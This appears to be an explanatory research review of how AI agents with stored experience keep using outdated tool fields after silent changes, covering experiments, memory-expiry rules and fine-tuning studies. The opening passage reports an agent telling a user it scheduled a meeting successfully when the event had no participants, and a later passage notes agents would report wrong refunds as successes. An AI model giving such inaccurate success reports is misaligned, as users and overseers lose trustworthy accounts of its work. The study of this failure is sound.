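In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scheduled a meeting and correctly listed the participants under "attendees". The calendar then renamed the field to "guests". When the user requested another meeting, the tool definition in the agent's context listed "guests", but the agent still wrote "attendees". The calendar accepted the call and saved an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event successfully. Without the earlier task, the same model correctly used "guests".

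This is the clearest kind of failure in the study, since the agent already had the answer. The 23% with incomplete documentation is harder to blame on the agents, because the user had explained the rule in the earlier request (for example, that priority 4 was the highest) and nothing in the final request or the documentation contradicted it. The agent could have discovered the change only by checking the saved result.

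The 63% success rate for agents without experience also includes lucky guesses. These agents always succeeded when the calendar measured events in minutes, but only 17% of the time when it used seconds.

These scores don't mean that an agent is better off forgetting. If *p* is the chance that a tool has silently changed, experience and inexperience do equally well when

$$100(1-p) + 23p = 63$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.48. With incomplete documentation, then, experience raises the success rate unless almost half of the remembered procedures are out of date. With complete documentation, agents without experience already do nearly as well as those with valid experience, so experience mainly saves lookups, and even a small chance of a silent change can outweigh its benefit.

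### Experienced agents stop checking

When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience always searched it before their first change, while agents with experience searched it in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition but still used the field, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

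Among runs with complete documentation and detailed tool definitions in which the agent used the old form, success depended almost entirely on whether the agent then read back what the service had saved. It did so in 97 runs, of which 94 succeeded, and 183 of the other 184 failed.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the same set of runs, Qwen3.8-Flash checked every result and always succeeded, while MiniMax-M3 never checked and succeeded 5% of the time. None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026, which may check their results more reliably.

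### Conversations, files, notes and scripts

In practice, agents seldom keep last week's conversation in their context, so Xu and colleagues also stored the experience in other ways and made the final task depend on it. For example, a user might name the members of a review panel, then later ask for a meeting "with my review panel". Without the earlier task, agents completed only 3 to 10% of these requests.

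| Where the agent kept its experience | Success, valid (%) | Success, outdated (%) | First call used the old form (%) | Searched documentation first (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier conversation, still in context | 100 | 47 | 83 | 2 |
| Memory file, shown in full | 99 | 72 | 37 | 24 |
| Three best-matching entries from that file | 96 | 76 | 27 | 34 |
| Skill: a reusable script and a note | 91 | 61 | 71 | 27 |

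Even outdated experience was far better than none here, because it supplied the names. Agents nearly always remembered the right people but entered their names in the wrong field.

The agents did better with written notes than with the full conversation. With notes, they looked things up more often, and many of the notes didn't mention the old form, although 60 to 73% of the memory files did. Scripts were worse than notes alone, perhaps because a working script has the old call built into it.

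More outdated experience lowered the agent's success rate further. On tasks that didn't need the earlier information, it fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. The agent had all the earlier tasks in its context, so the result may not apply to an agent that retrieves only a few records.

### What makes an agent look again

Xu and colleagues tried several ways to make agents with outdated experience notice the change. In the table, the system prompt is the standing instructions an agent sees before any request. A dash means they didn't test that combination.

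| What they added | Success, complete documentation (%) | Model calls per task | Success, incomplete documentation (%) | Model calls per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46 | 4.0 | 23 | 4.8 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50 | 3.9 | — | — |
| "Read the documentation first", in the system prompt | 29 | 4.0 | — | — |
| "Read the documentation first", in the request | 99 | 3.7 | 25 | 5.1 |
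| The documentation itself, in the system prompt | 54 | 3.5 | — | — |
| The documentation itself, in the request | 99 | 2.9 | — | — |
| Service returns what it saved after every change | 79 | 4.6 | — | — |
| "Check the saved result and correct it" | 91 | 6.5 | 69 | 10.6 |

Announcing the update hardly helped. Labelling a memory file with the version it came from reduced the loss caused by outdated experience only from 27 to 20 points. Better version tracking won't solve the problem if agents ignore the labels.

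The instruction to read the documentation did harm when placed in the system prompt, where the agents saw it during both tasks. They followed it 98% of the time in the first task and 4% in the second, presumably because they thought they already knew the answer. The same sentence worked almost perfectly in the final request, as long as the documentation contained the answer. Even when nothing has changed, it makes the agent read 40% more input tokens, and an average task takes 3.6 model calls instead of 2.9.

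Only checking the result helped much with incomplete documentation, but it took more than twice as many model calls as a task with valid experience (2.9 or 3.1). Showing the result automatically takes fewer model calls but is less reliable. In 59 of the 77 runs that still failed this way, the agent saw the wrong result and didn't try to correct it.

A calendar event is easy to correct after a check, but a payment may not be. If the refund tool switched from cents to dollars, an agent used to entering 6000 for a $60 refund would pay the customer $6,000 before it could check the result. For payments, the tool should reject amounts above the agreed sum or show the agent a preview. It should also reject fields it doesn't recognize, which would turn many silent changes into errors. Xu and colleagues also suggest this but didn't test it.

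### Why histories written by researchers hide the problem

Researchers who test agent memory often write the agent's history themselves instead of having the agent do the earlier task. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods using outdated experience. Agents succeeded 88% of the time when given a written history in which the agent made the right call and then checked the result, compared with 46% when they had done the earlier task themselves. Agents given the written history copied the check along with the call, and 84% of them read back their result, compared with 30% after doing the earlier task themselves.

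When Xu and colleagues removed the check from the written history, success fell to 58%. A study that used only the version with the check would have measured about a fifth of the real loss. Agents seem to copy good habits from past records as readily as outdated field names, so storing examples that include a check might help, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this in real use.

### Records and lessons that can expire

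For retrieval memory, one option is to delete records that stop working. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deletes a record after enough uses if its average usefulness *u* over all *n* uses is at or below a threshold β:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} u_m \leq \beta$$

Judging usefulness against the correct answers raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged usefulness instead, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

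The rule would also react slowly to a changed tool. Suppose a refund record has worked 20 times, with *u* = 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the threshold β is 0.5. After the change, it would take 20 wrong refunds to bring the average down to the threshold. An average over only the last few uses would react faster. Both averages need a separate check for wrong refunds, because the agent would report nearly all of them as successes.

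In guidance memory, the wording of a lesson affects whether it stays useful after a tool changes. If a refund tool stops taking amounts in dollars, "Enter refunds in dollars" becomes false, but "After a refund, look up the amount paid" is still useful. Benchmarks with fixed tools can't measure this difference. AgentScope's *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* reports that guidance from past tool calls raised Qwen3-8B's overall score from 74.5% to 81.1% on three such benchmarks, but this is little evidence of how well the guidance would work after an update. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) proposes storing a check function with each recorded procedure, so that the program can test whether a step worked without relying on the agent to remember to check.

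### Whether updated weights show the same fault

Xu and colleagues didn't test weight updates, but other studies have trained models on one set of tools and tested them on another. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about places and ticket prices. They trained one with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate recorded successful runs, and the other with GRPO.

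In one test, a tool for adult ticket prices kept its name, but its new description ruled out that use, which a new tool took over. The rate of calls to the old tool was 1.6% for the untrained model, 4.8% after GRPO and 23.4% after fine-tuning. Overall accuracy fell from 91.4% to 64.3% with GRPO and from 82.3% to 40.8% with fine-tuning. So trained weights can also favor a tool's old use, and the imitation in fine-tuning makes this worse. Still, both trained models did better than the untrained one, which scored 20.6%.

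The habit can persist even when the model mentions the new rule. After a discount factor changed to 0.1, the fine-tuned model correctly wrote that it had to divide 18.8 by 0.1, but it answered 94, which is 18.8 divided by 0.2, a factor from its training.

After tools changed, a trained model sometimes did worse than an untrained one. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, turned the ALFWorld household tasks into tool calls, then merged the 13 tools into 5 with new names. A model trained with GRPO on the old tools, with one-line descriptions, completed 2.7% of the tasks with the new ones, compared with 13.5% for the untrained model. Although the agent got an error after every malformed call, 81.2% of calls were malformed with a related training method, and some used tool names that existed in neither version. With fuller descriptions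 and hints during both training and testing, success fell only from 86.9% to 69.6%.

Training on tools that change seems to help more directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, gave agents descriptions of old tools while the server ran new ones. On the easier questions, the score of a model fine-tuned on fixed tools fell from 70.2% to 20.4% under an unfamiliar set of changes. The score of a model trained to recover from such changes fell only from 66.7% to 61.6%. But that model learned from error messages, which silent changes don't produce.

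All these models finished training before the tools changed. An agent that keeps training while in use could in principle unlearn an old habit, but it learns nothing from GRPO when every attempt earns the same reward. If the refund agent always entered 60, its rewards would all be the same, whether a reliable check marked every attempt wrong or the tool's acceptance counted as success. The agent would first need a reason to try 6000, such as current documentation included in the request.
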